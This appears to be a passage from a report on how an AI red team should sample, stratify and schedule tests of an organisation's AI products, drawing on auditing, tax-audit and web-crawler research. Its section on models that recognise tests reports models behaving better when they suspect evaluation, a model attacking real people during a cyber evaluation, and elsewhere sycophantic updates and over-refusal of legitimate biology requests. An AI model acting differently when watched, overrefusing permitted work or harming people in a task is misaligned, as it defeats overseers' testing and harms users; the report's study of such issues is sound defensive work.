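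First suppose that the tests never miss a flaw. If one of the 72 products is flawed, the chance that it is among the 60 left out of the sample is 60/72. If a second is flawed, the chance that it was also left out is 59/71, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that the sample included no flawed products, which is 5.8% if 14 are flawed and 4.6% if 15 are. With a 5% cutoff, up to 14 of the 72 products, or 19%, could therefore be flawed despite a clean result.

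Real tests miss some flaws, so a flawed product can be drawn and still pass. Veterinary scientists have the same problem when they check whether a herd is infected. They use a formula by Cameron and Baldock, which *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the “clean trade” of aquatic animals* sets out for shipments of salamanders. If the tests raise no false alarms, the chance of 12 clean results when d products are flawed is

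Σ [C(d, y) × C(72 − d, 12 − y) ÷ C(72, 12)] × (1 − D)^y

Here y is the number of flawed products in the sample, D is the detection rate, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a things. The part in square brackets is the chance of drawing exactly y flawed products, and the last part is the chance that the testers miss the flaws in all y of them. The sum runs over every possible y.

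| Test given to each of the 12 | Detection rate | Pair-weeks | Flawed products still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 100% | – | Up to 14 of 72 |
| Full engagement | 80% | 48 | Up to 18 of 72 |
| Light check | 18% | 6 | All 72 |

Clean results from all 12 light checks can't rule out the possibility that every low-tier product is flawed. Each check has an 82% chance of missing a flaw, so even if every product had one, all 12 checks would come back clean about 9% of the time.

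Light checks can give a tighter limit than the full engagements, for less work, if the team runs enough of them. Checking all 72 products would take 36 pair-weeks, and if every result were clean, at most 14 products could be flawed. But this limit depends heavily on the detection rate. If testers spent the first quarter of a pair-week learning how each product works, the limit for 72 light checks would rise to 29, while the limit for 12 full engagements would rise only to 19. A light check is also likely to find only the easier flaws, so the team should measure its detection rate with planted flaws before relying on light checks.

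If testers find a flaw in one of the 12 products, the best estimate is that six of the 72 are flawed. The upper limit is 22, even with perfect tests. The team should then find out what caused the flaw and look for the same cause elsewhere. For example, if the product's owner had turned off a standard filter, checking which other owners did the same will probably help more than drawing another sample.

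### The rule of three

When every test comes back clean, dividing three by the number of tests gives a quick estimate of the upper limit on the share of products that are flawed. If a share p of products is flawed and the tests are perfect, the chance that n random tests all come back clean is about (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. A surgeon with 100 trouble-free operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

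In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of an error rate above 5% is acceptably low. This fits the rule, since three divided by 60 is 5%.

Eypasch and colleagues state the rule for samples of more than 30. For 12 tests, the rule gives 25%, while the exact limit for a very large group is 22%. In the low tier, the exact limit falls to 19% because the sample is a sixth of the whole group.

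The number of random samples needed depends little on the size of the group, unless the group is very small. For a survey of African swine fever on an island in Timor-Leste, *Use of Field Based Loop Mediated Isothermal Amplification (LAMP) Technology* calculated that 29 clean random samples from a population of 5,000 would be enough to rule out an infection rate of 10%. A company with 2,500 AI products therefore needs only slightly more tests than one with 250 to make the same claim about its portfolio. This favours large organisations, because the tests are a smaller share of their work.

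A small team can't test enough products to support a strong claim about all of them. To show that fewer than four of its 72 low-tier products are flawed, the invented team would need to test 38 of them and find no flaws, even if its tests never missed one. At four pair-weeks per product, that would take 152 pair-weeks, more than the team has in a year.

Some statisticians object to using the upper limit at all. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that cautious limits can backfire when people use them in later decisions, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". If the team put 19% into the formula for V as each low-tier product's chance of a flaw, it would overrate the low tier and take time from products that need it more.

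Alternatively, the team can combine the sample with earlier test results. Suppose testers had found one flawed product among 20 similar ones. Adding the 12 clean results makes one in 32, or about 3%, so the team would expect about two flawed products among the 60 it didn't draw. This estimate depends on someone's judgement of which earlier products were similar, and a sceptical board member may disagree. The team should plan its work with the estimate, which is better for that purpose than the upper limit, but give the board the upper limit as well.

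A report to the board might read: "We drew 12 of 72 low-tier products at random, gave each a four-pair-week engagement and found no serious flaws. Assuming we find 80% of serious flaws, we would get a result this clean less than 5% of the time if 19 or more of the 72 products had serious flaws." The report should not claim a 95% chance that the low tier is safe, because the calculation doesn't support that.

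### Dividing a sample between tiers

In a stratified sample, the team divides the products into groups, called strata, and draws at random from each. Risk tiers make natural strata. The PCAOB notes that auditors may be able to use smaller samples if they first sort items into fairly similar groups. It also has auditors individually examine any item for which they can't justify relying on a sample. By the same reasoning, the team would test all 12 high-tier products and sample only from the other two tiers.

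The simplest way to divide a sample is in proportion to the size of each stratum. For 12 tests, that means four in the medium tier and eight in the low tier. A more precise method, called Neyman allocation, also gives more tests to strata where the results vary more. For a yes-or-no result, variation is greatest when half the products are flawed and falls to zero when all or none are. Each stratum's share of the tests is proportional to

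N × √(p(1 − p))

where N is the number of products in the stratum and p is the share expected to be flawed. If the team expects flaws in 20% of the medium tier and 5% of the low tier, this comes to 14.4 and 15.7, so each tier gets about six tests.

Stratifying the sample improves the estimate only slightly. With perfect tests, the typical error in the estimated number of flawed products is about 8.9 without strata, 8.7 with proportional allocation and 8.2 with Neyman allocation. All three methods give poor estimates, since the expected number of flawed products is only about 11.

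Splitting a small sample across tiers also weakens what the team can claim about each one. If six products from the low tier tested clean, up to 27 of the tier's 72 products could still be flawed, even with perfect tests. So a team with few random tests should decide which tier it most needs to make a claim about and draw most of its sample from that tier.

If the team does sample more than one tier, it has to estimate the number of flawed products in each tier separately. If it finds one flaw in six medium-tier tests and none in six low-tier tests, the estimate is six flawed products, all in the medium tier. Treating the 12 tests as one sample would wrongly give an estimate of nine.

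### Targeting and estimation in US tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) also has to find problems and estimate how much it has missed, and it uses separate audits for each task. Most audits target returns that look wrong, while about 15,000 random audits a year help to estimate how much tax people underreport. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could do both (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2022).

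Adaptive bin sampling starts with a model that predicts how much unpaid tax an audit of each return would find. The method then groups returns with similar predictions into bins. It repeatedly picks a bin at random, with better odds for bins with more predicted unpaid tax, and draws a return at random from that bin. A setting controls how strongly the odds favour those bins.

The method sets every return's chance of selection, so the researchers can correct for the targeting. They weight each audited return by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a return with a one-in-ten chance counts as ten. This is called Horvitz–Thompson estimation, and it is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero over many repetitions.

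Henderson and colleagues simulated the method on random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew. In each simulated year, the method could choose 600 of more than 10,000 returns. It received the results a year late, as the IRS usually would, so its choices in the first two years were random. They ran each method 20 times on different subsets of the data.

| Method | Tax found | Bias of the estimate | Spread of the estimate | Audits that changed nothing |
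|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted audits only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% targeted, 10% random, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| 90% targeted, 10% random, estimate from the random audits | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, set for revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, set for a steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
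| Random audits only | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Bias is how far the average estimate was from the truth, and spread is how much the estimates varied between runs. The estimate from the 10% of audits chosen at random is unbiased in theory, so its 4.3% error comes from the small sample.

Purely random audits found less than a third as much tax as any other method. The differences in tax found among the other methods were within the margin of error. Estimates from the steadier version of adaptive bins varied 1.7 times as much as those from random audits. They varied about a third less than estimates based only on the 10% random share, but the steadier version found slightly less tax.

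Adaptive bins did not give the most accurate estimates, though. Counting both bias and spread, the steadier version had a typical error of about 25%, compared with 19% for targeted audits alone and 10% for the model with a 10% random share. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bins because the IRS needs a provably unbiased estimate, and nobody can guarantee how wrong a model's estimate will be.

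A red team has no such legal requirement, but it also lacks the thousands of audits used to train the model. The most useful finding for a red team is probably that making 10% of the audits random reduced the bias of the model's estimate by more than half, with little loss of revenue. The evidence comes from a simulation on past returns, so it can't show how taxpayers would respond to a new way of choosing audits.

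The invented team could use the same weighting without a model. Suppose it tests all 12 high-tier products, a random 12 of the 36 medium-tier ones and a random six of the 72 low-tier ones. Each flawed product then counts as one in the high tier, three in the medium tier and 12 in the low tier. If testers find flaws in three high-tier products, two medium-tier ones and one low-tier one, the estimate is 3 + 6 + 12 = 21 flawed products, before allowing for flaws they missed. If the low-tier product had been sound, the estimate would have been 9. The method is unbiased, but with 30 engagements one result can more than double the estimate.

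### Selection that nobody can predict

Random selection also makes it harder for people to prepare for a test. The PCAOB's *Basics of Inspections* explains that the board chooses most of the audits it inspects by risk and the rest at random, "to provide an element of unpredictability". The inspected firm can't influence the choice.

Preparing for a possible test is welcome if the product's owner fixes flaws, but harmful if the owner switches on a stricter filter for the week of the test. An owner who knows that low-tier products never get engagements may do neither.

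Inspection games, a branch of game theory, model this choice. Suppose an owner can save 2 units of work by skipping the usual precautions, but doing so leaves a serious flaw in the product. If testers find the flaw, the owner loses 10 units to delays and urgent repairs. Skipping stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches 20%. Since a full engagement finds 80% of flaws, each product would need at least a 25% chance of being tested, so the team would have to test at least 18 of the 72 low-tier products a year.

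A draw of 12 gives each owner only a 13% chance of getting caught, which wouldn't deter this owner. The organisation could still deter them by raising the penalty above 15 units, for instance by holding back the product's next release until the owner has redone the precautions. Testing the same 18 products every year would give the owners of the other 54 no reason to take care, however severe the penalty.

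Security games add an attacker who knows the defender's plan but not the result of each random draw. Suppose the team can test one of two products before an attack, and testing a product always leads to a repair that stops an attack through it. An attack would do 90 units of harm through the customer-service agent or 30 through the contract drafter, and the attacker picks the product with the higher expected harm.

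| Team's plan | Attacker's choice | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| Always test the agent | Drafter | 30 |
| Test each half of the time | Agent | 45 |
| Test the agent 75% of the time | Either | 22.5 |

Let q be the chance that the team tests the agent. Attacking the agent then does 90 × (1 − q) of expected harm, and attacking the drafter does 30 × q. If one were larger, the attacker would choose that product, and the team could do better by testing it more often. The best plan therefore makes the two equal, which happens when q is 75%. The agent gets most of the tests because it could do three times as much harm, so unpredictable selection doesn't mean giving every product the same chance.

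This argument is stronger for owners than for outside attackers. Owners hear which products the team tested and can spot a pattern. An outside attacker usually can't see the schedule, and can learn more about a product by trying to attack it than by knowing when it was tested.

Evidence suggests that inspections can be predictable even when the inspector tries to avoid it. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process* presents a model that uses only public information to predict which audits by the four largest accounting firms the PCAOB would inspect, and its predictions closely matched the actual inspections. The paper suggests that the PCAOB relies too much on conspicuous events, such as corrected accounts or a new finance chief. A red team that always tests AI products after a bad headline would be just as easy to predict.

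Predictability alone doesn't prove that anyone exploited it. Henderson and colleagues describe the evidence on whether tax audits deter evasion as mixed, and note that little is known about how likely taxpayers think an audit is. The random draw can't deter owners who don't know about it, so the organisation should announce that any product may be tested but keep secret which ones will be and when.

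### Rare catastrophes and determined attackers

A small random sample will probably miss a single disastrous product. If one of the 72 low-tier products could cause a catastrophe, a random sample of 12 has a one-in-six chance of including it. If testing that product would reveal the flaw 80% of the time, the team has about a 13% chance of finding it. The team should look for such products directly rather than rely on random sampling, using the time it has set aside for possible catastrophes.

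A random sample of products is valid even though attackers don't choose their targets at random, because only the choice of products is random. Within each product, testers should attack as cleverly and persistently as they can. But the share of products found to be flawed is not the chance of a successful attack. If 5% of products are flawed, an attacker who tries them all will find one that works, so a low share may be little comfort.

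The results therefore cover only flaws that testers like these can find. The PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* similarly warns that the board's inspection reports provide no assurance about deficiencies they don't describe.

### Models that recognise tests

A clean result may also mislead if the model behaves better because it suspects a test. The auditing standard AS 1105 cautions that employees may likewise carry out a procedure differently when an auditor is observing them.

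AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warned that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. In 96% of runs in one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

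The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line to the instructions that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

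Anthropic's own audits also suggest that awareness of a test affects what models do. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts and 36% of Opus 5.5's, the company's method linked this awareness to a specific choice the model made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of whether those choices made the models look safer or less safe, or by how much.

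Tests can also make models look worse than they are. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was measuring shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A team therefore can't correct for the difference between tests and real use by assuming that every model is slightly worse than it looks.

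The problem could greatly weaken the claim about the low tier. If every flaw stays hidden in half of the engagements because the model recognises the test, the detection rate falls from 80% to 40%. After 12 clean results, up to 39 of the 72 products could then still be flawed, compared with 18 before. If the flaws never appear in tests, clean results rule out nothing, however many products the team draws.

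However, many serious flaws don't depend on the model's choices. A connector that lets outsiders read private files will do so whether or not the model detects that it's being tested. The problem mainly affects claims about those choices, such as whether an agent will ignore a restriction in order to finish a task.

Harmful behaviour in a test is still informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with an AISI cyber evaluation. In re-creations of the test, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model believes it is in a simulation. So a team should act on the flaws it finds and be more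 cautious about clean results.

A team can check for this problem with little extra work by running some tests twice, with and without a line that identifies them as tests and describes what they measure. If the results differ a lot, the team should report that clean results may not carry over to real use. The team can also base its tests on real tasks and compare the results with records of the product in use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a similar combination of fixed tests, monitoring in deployment and adversarial audits.

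### How large the random share should be

There seems to be no accepted standard for the random share. The PCAOB doesn't publish its percentage, and the 10% in the tax study came to 60 audits a year, twice the invented team's total number of engagements. For a small team, the number of random tests matters more than the percentage.

Each random engagement replaces one that would be more likely to find a flaw. In the screening example, an engagement on a flagged product had a 20% chance of finding a flaw. If 5% of low-tier products are flawed, a random engagement there has a 4% chance. The table shows what the team gains and gives up with different numbers of random engagements in the low tier.

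| Random engagements a year | Share of the team's time | Flawed products still possible after clean results | Flawed products missed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | Up to 56 of 72 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 20% | Up to 34 of 72 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 40% | Up to 18 of 72 | 1.9 |

Three engagements a year give almost no assurance, though they might still reveal that a product is in the wrong tier. Twelve would take as much time as testing the entire high tier. Six is a reasonable compromise if the organisation needs to make a claim about its low-tier products. The team would find about one fewer flaw elsewhere each year, and after two years it would have about 12 results to combine. A team that runs 100 engagements a year could do 12 in one year with 12% of its time.

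The team can combine two years' results only if the products have changed little and the tests were equally deep. It should also put the first year's six products back into the second year's draw. It may draw one of them again and learn slightly less about the tier, but if it left them out, their owners would know that their products wouldn't be tested that year.

If nobody needs a claim about the low tier, the random share can be smaller. The independent reviewer already re-checks the tiers of 12 random low-tier products each year. The team could run full engagements on three of those 12, chosen at random, and spend the rest of its time where it expects to find flaws.

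## When to test again

A clean result describes a product as it was during the test. It can go out of date if the product's owner changes its instructions, data or permissions, if a supplier replaces the model or a tool, or if people start using the product for something new. It can also go out of date if attackers learn a method that the testers didn't know, which makes the product less safe even though it hasn't changed.

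The team can re-test each product on fixed dates or after a trigger, an event that calls for a new test. To choose, it needs to know which events affect a product's safety and how quickly new flaws appear.

### Model updates that changed behaviour

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, reinforce their doubts and anger, and urge them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One rewarded the model based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

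The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of early users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody had told them to look for flattery, and no release test measured it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

An organisation that re-tested only when OpenAI announced a change could have missed this update, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and didn't proactively announce it. Even an immediate re-test would have found the problem only if the testers had posed as people it is dangerous to agree with, such as a patient who wants to stop taking a medicine.

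Other updates have also changed how models respond to dangerous requests. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) ran the same 726 attack prompts on four models and later on their successors. Attacks succeeded more often on the newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and slightly less often on those from Mistral and Alibaba. The paper's figures for the size of these changes are inconsistent, so it is useful only for the general finding that updates can make models either more or less vulnerable to attack.

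*RAW* (2026) compared three versions of GPT-4 using records of real conversations. Among the 10% of messages with the highest moderation risk scores, the March 2023 version refused 11%, the November 2023 version 42% and the January 2024 version 26%. Some of the difference may be because users sent different messages to each version. Still, a team that tested a product using the November version should not have assumed that its results held for the January version.

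Some updates change nothing that a test can measure. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave three versions of Claude Opus 141 prompts about biological research, five times each. Going by the majority of the five answers, versions 4.5 and 4.6 refused the same prompts. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that 4.6 had answered, and answered none that 4.6 had refused. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all 23 going the same way would be about one in four million. The extra refusals were of legitimate requests, and 4.7 was no better at catching harmful ones. Such refusals would be a fault in a laboratory assistant, but testers who look only for successful attacks would miss them.

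*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) concludes that one version of a model is reasonably representative of its family. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, unnecessary refusals on a benchmark about toxic language rose only from 6.6% to 8.6%, while harmful answers stayed below 0.12%. The conclusion may hold for average rates on a benchmark, but an attacker needs only one request that the new version handles worse. A new model version should therefore always trigger some testing, though not always a full engagement.

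### Changes around the model

A product's safety can change while its model stays the same. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) tested models alone and then inside software that turns them into research agents. In several combinations of model and software, attacks succeeded much more often than they did against the model alone, and many of these increases came with fewer refusals.

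Even a different interface can change how a model behaves. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes a test in which models were asked to rate the reliability of a racist pseudo-scientific statement. One model refused all 15 times in one interface, but the same version gave the statement a score of 25 every time through the API, the connection that programmers use. So a team that tests one product through its chat window can't assume that another product that calls the same model through the API is equally cautious.

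Filters can also disappear from part of a system. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's contractors exchanged 133 million messages with its models over 11 months without the filters that block help with biological weapons. When Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026, it also downgraded a safety verdict it had reached in February. Testing the public product would not have exposed the gap, because the contractors reached the models by a different route.

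Changes in use are harder to notice because nobody has to approve them. OpenAI writes that people had started asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier. For an internal product, the team could ask the owners twice a year who uses it and for what, or have software sort a sample of conversations by subject.

Attackers can become more capable without any change in the product. The models that broke into AISI's best-defended test network in December 2026 could do things that earlier testers could not have automated at low cost. A product that resisted automated attacks a year earlier may not resist attacks by these models.

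### Which events should be triggers

The EU code's safety chapter, on the Future of Life Institute's website, has a fairly complete list of triggers for a new assessment. It requires a developer to update its risk report when the developer has reason to think its earlier safety argument no longer holds. Reasons include further training, new tools, more computing power for each answer, new uses, serious incidents or near misses with a similar model, and better testing methods. If the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

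Developers also run lighter checks at trigger points that they choose and justify themselves. In its example framework, METR suggests running them after each phase of further training, each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and before a model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. METR leaves a blank for the developer to explain this choice. So these lists come from sensible reasoning about what could go wrong, and the evidence that particular events matter comes mostly from the cases above.

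For the invented organisation, the list might look like this:

| Trigger | First response |
|---|---|
| New model version, or further training | Repeat all saved attacks, then test the riskiest products by hand |
| New tool, connector or permission | Test what the product can now do |
| Filter removed, or a new route to the model | Restore the filter, or test without it |
| New kind of user or use | Reassign the risk tier and test the new use |
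| Incident in a similar product | Try the same attack the same day |
| Newly published attack | Try it on every product with the affected component |

A trigger is news that changes p, the chance that a product has a serious flaw. Suppose a medium-tier product has a possible harm of 40, a 5% chance of a flaw and a 90% chance that its owner acts in time. A full engagement is then worth 1.4. If the owner lets the product read email from strangers and the chance of a flaw rises to 30%, the engagement is worth 8.6, and the product moves ahead of most others on the team's list. If the owner only changes the colour of the buttons, p and the product's place on the list stay the same.

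### Working out the interval

Suppose serious flaws appear in a product at random, at an average rate of m a year, and each test finds and clears all of them. The chance that the product is still free of flaws t years after a test is exp(−mt). If tests are T years apart, averaging this chance over the interval gives the share of time the product has no flaws. The share of time it has at least one is therefore

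1 − (1 − exp(−mT)) ÷ (mT)

| Time between tests | Flawed at 0.5 new flaws a year | Flawed at 12 new flaws a year |
|---|---|---|
| Two years | 37% of the time | 96% |
| One year | 21% | 92% |
| Six months | 12% | 83% |
| One month | 2% | 37% |
| One day | Under 0.1% | 1.6% |

Testing every six months instead of every year makes the slowly changing product fairly safe. The fast-changing product is still flawed most of the time, because a clean result holds for only about a month. Monthly full engagements would take 48 pair-weeks a year, as much as the whole high tier, and the product would still be flawed more than a third of the time.

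Such a product needs automated checks on every change before it reaches users. If the checks caught only 60% of new flaws, 4.8 a year would still get through, and with a yearly engagement the product would be flawed 79% of the time. The checks would have to catch 95% to bring this down to 25%. If they can't, the owner could combine the year's changes into two releases and have the experts test each before it goes out, or limit what the product can do.

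Real tests also miss flaws. If each full engagement has an 80% chance of clearing the product of flaws, the slowly changing product is flawed 28% of the time with yearly tests and 16% with half-yearly ones. The team could also divide the same four pair-weeks into shorter, more frequent tests. The last column of this table assumes that testers spend a quarter of a pair-week at the start of each test relearning the product.

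| Four pair-weeks a year | Flawed, with no preparation | Flawed, with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 28% of the time | 29% |
| Two tests | 25% | 27% |
| Four tests | 24% | 30% |

Two tests of two pair-weeks each are slightly better than one long test. Dividing the time further gains almost nothing, and it makes things worse if each test needs preparation.

The team can estimate m from its own records. Suppose it re-tests 30 products a year after clean results and finds serious new flaws in nine. Allowing for the 20% of flaws it misses, about 37.5% of the products have developed a flaw, a rate of about 0.47 a year. With so few products, the true rate could be between about 0.2 and 1, so a yearly test would leave a product flawed between about 9% and 36% of the time. The estimate also counts some old flaws that the previous test missed, but it is still a better basis for choosing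 an interval than copying another organisation's.

### The web crawler result

It seems natural to test products in proportion to how often they change. The same approach once seemed natural for web crawlers, the programs that revisit pages to keep a search engine's copies up to date. A crawler can't visit every page constantly, and *Synchronizing a Database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 1999) studied how to divide its visits. The paper measures freshness as the share of copies that are up to date, which is one minus the formula above.

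Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that a web crawler always keeps more of its copies fresh by visiting every page equally often than by visiting pages in proportion to how often they change. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and the crawler can make one visit a day. A fresh copy of the busy page will soon be out of date, while a fresh copy of the quiet one may stay accurate for hours. By their rough calculation, visiting the quiet page gains nine times as much.

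The best plan isn't quite equal visits either. In an example with five pages and five visits a day, it depends on the aim:

| Changes a day | Visits a day to keep most copies fresh | Visits a day to keep copies from getting very old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.09 |

The crawler stops visiting the page that changes fastest when the goal is to keep as many copies as possible up to date, but it visits fast-changing pages slightly more often when the goal is to limit how long copies stay out of date.

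Cho and Garcia-Molina also recorded daily changes to about 720,000 pages on 270 popular sites for four months. From these rates of change, they predicted how many of a crawler's copies of 100 million pages would be up to date if it made enough visits to refresh each page once a month on average. If it visited pages in proportion to how often they changed, 12% of the copies would be up to date. Visiting every page equally often would raise this to 57%, and the best schedule would raise it to 62%, so most of the gain comes from avoiding the proportional rule.

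A red team can't ignore its fastest-changing product, because that product may be the medication adviser. The crawler calculation treats all pages as equally important. The researchers expected that a page twice as important should get more visits, but not necessarily twice as many. The calculation also treats a copy as either right or wrong, so a second change to the page does no further damage, whereas a second flaw in an AI product can do further harm.

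If every flaw adds the same harm for as long as it lasts, the best number of tests for each product is proportional to the square root of m, its rate of new flaws. Suppose one product gets one new flaw a year, another gets nine, and the team can run four tests a year, each of which clears every flaw in the product tested. Dividing the tests equally leaves an average of 2.5 flaws present across the two products, as does dividing them in proportion to m. The square-root rule gives one test to the first product and three to the second, which leaves an average of 2.0. It can therefore make sense to test a fast-changing product more often, but the number of tests should rise less than proportionally with the rate of new flaws.

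Regular timing also helps. When a crawler visits as often as pages change, regular visits keep 63% of copies fresh, while visits at completely random times keep 50%. Unpredictable testing keeps owners careful, but it leaves more of the team's results out of date. A team could reduce this drawback by drawing each test date at random from a two-month window instead of from the whole year.

### Combining the calendar with triggers

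Testing on a fixed schedule wastes tests on products that haven't changed, and a product that changes the day after its test may wait a year for the next one. Retesting in response to events is faster, but it depends on somebody noticing the event and reporting it, and an owner who wants to avoid a delay may describe a change as minor. Scheduled tests catch what event-based testing misses, such as a new use, an unannounced update or a flaw the last test didn't find.

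A team that tests on a schedule and also checks products at triggers can schedule its tests further apart. If a product would otherwise get 0.5 new flaws a year and checks at triggers stop 60% of them, the rate falls to 0.2. With a perfect test every two years, the product would be flawed 18% of the time. If the team ignored triggers and ran the same test every year, the product would be flawed 21% of the time.

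*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) is about scheduling a web crawler's visits when the signals that a page has changed are unreliable. A red team can do the equivalent by recording which triggers led to findings. If 20 reports of new instructions lead to no flaws and four new connectors lead to two flaws, the team should respond to new connectors first and give new instructions an automated check.

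### Choosing and ordering repeat tests

When programmers change software, they run regression tests, which are saved tests that check whether everything that used to work still does. Running them all can take too long, so programmers run only the tests that use the changed code, or they start with the tests most likely to fail.

A common score for an order of tests is the average percentage of faults detected, or APFD. For n tests and k faults, it is

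1 − (sum of the positions at which each fault first appears) ÷ (n × k) + 1 ÷ (2n)

Suppose the team has ten saved attacks for the contract drafter, and after an update two of them each expose a different new flaw. The score is 0.15 if those two run eighth and tenth, and 0.90 if they run first and second. Running all ten attacks finds both flaws in either order, but with the second order the owner can start repairs almost immediately, and testers who run out of time after five attacks still find both.

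*Prioritizing Test Cases for Regression Testing* (Rothermel, Untch and colleagues, 2001) compared several ways of ordering tests, including by how much code each test runs. All of them found faults sooner, even the one that took the least effort. *Predictive Test Selection* (Machalica and colleagues, 2019) describes how Facebook trained a model on past test results to choose which tests to run after each change. This halved the cost of computing for testing, while still reporting over 95% of individual test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because a faulty change often fails several tests, and one reported failure is enough to reveal the change.

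A red team can use its map of products and components to select tests in the same way. When the file connector changes, the team can repeat only the attacks that involve files. This doesn't work when the model changes, because further training can affect any behaviour, as OpenAI found. The team should then repeat every saved attack, starting with those that have succeeded most often against similar products, and run each one several times on both the old and the new version.

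Saved attacks, like benchmarks, can't find new kinds of failure, but automated tools can now look for them. Anthropic set a goal of developing an internal method that would find at least as many serious ways past its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounties (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). In October 2026 it reported that an automated system had met the goal in a comparison with bounties on the biological filters that ran from April to September. The comparison covers one kind of filter at a company with far more resources than most red teams, but it suggests that a check at each change can include a search for new attacks as well as a repeat of the old ones.

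### Intervals that organisations already use

Four published rules set an interval for testing or reviewing risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, commits the company to reporting on its models' risks every three to six months. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, and within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. The EU code requires an update at least every six months for a developer's most capable models. Similarly safe models are exempt, and the developer can also skip an update if the model hasn't changed or a more capable one will replace it within a month.

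PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, requires penetration tests (attempts by experts to break into a system) at least once a year and after any significant change. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires the financial firms that supervisors select to undergo threat-led tests, which imitate real attacks on their live systems, at least every three years. Supervisors can ask a firm to test more or less often.

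The table shows how often a product would be flawed at each review interval if every review cleared all its flaws and nothing prompted a test between reviews. The first assumption is optimistic, because reporting a flaw doesn't fix it.

| Rule | Longest interval | Flawed at 0.5 new flaws a year | Flawed at 2 new flaws a year | What the interval rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | 6 months | 12% | 37% | Convention, and experience of rushed work |
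| EU code's model reports | 6 months | 12% | 37% | Convention |
| Payment-card tests | 1 year | 21% | 57% | Convention |
| EU threat-led tests | 3 years | 48% | 83% | Convention, and probably the expense of each test |

None of the four rules comes with a measured rate at which flaws appear. Anthropic has published the most about its reasons. Its first policy set a three-month interval for testing models, and in 2024 it finished one round three days late (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the extra days had improved the tests, so it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. This is evidence of how long good testing takes, but it doesn't show how quickly risk grows.

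The intervals differ partly because the rules cover different things. A threat-led test of a bank can take many months, so a bank that had to start one every six months could be testing continuously. The payment-card rule is probably the best model for an AI red team because it combines a yearly minimum with a trigger for testing sooner. The team could shorten the interval for products that change quickly or could do great harm, which follows SR 26-2's principle that oversight should be proportionate to a model's importance.

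### Reserving time for unplanned tests

The organisation controls the timing of many events that trigger a retest. If an owner wants to add a connector, the release can wait until the testers are free, as the EU code requires for deliberate changes. The team needs to reserve time mainly for events it can't postpone, such as a supplier's update, an incident or a new attack.

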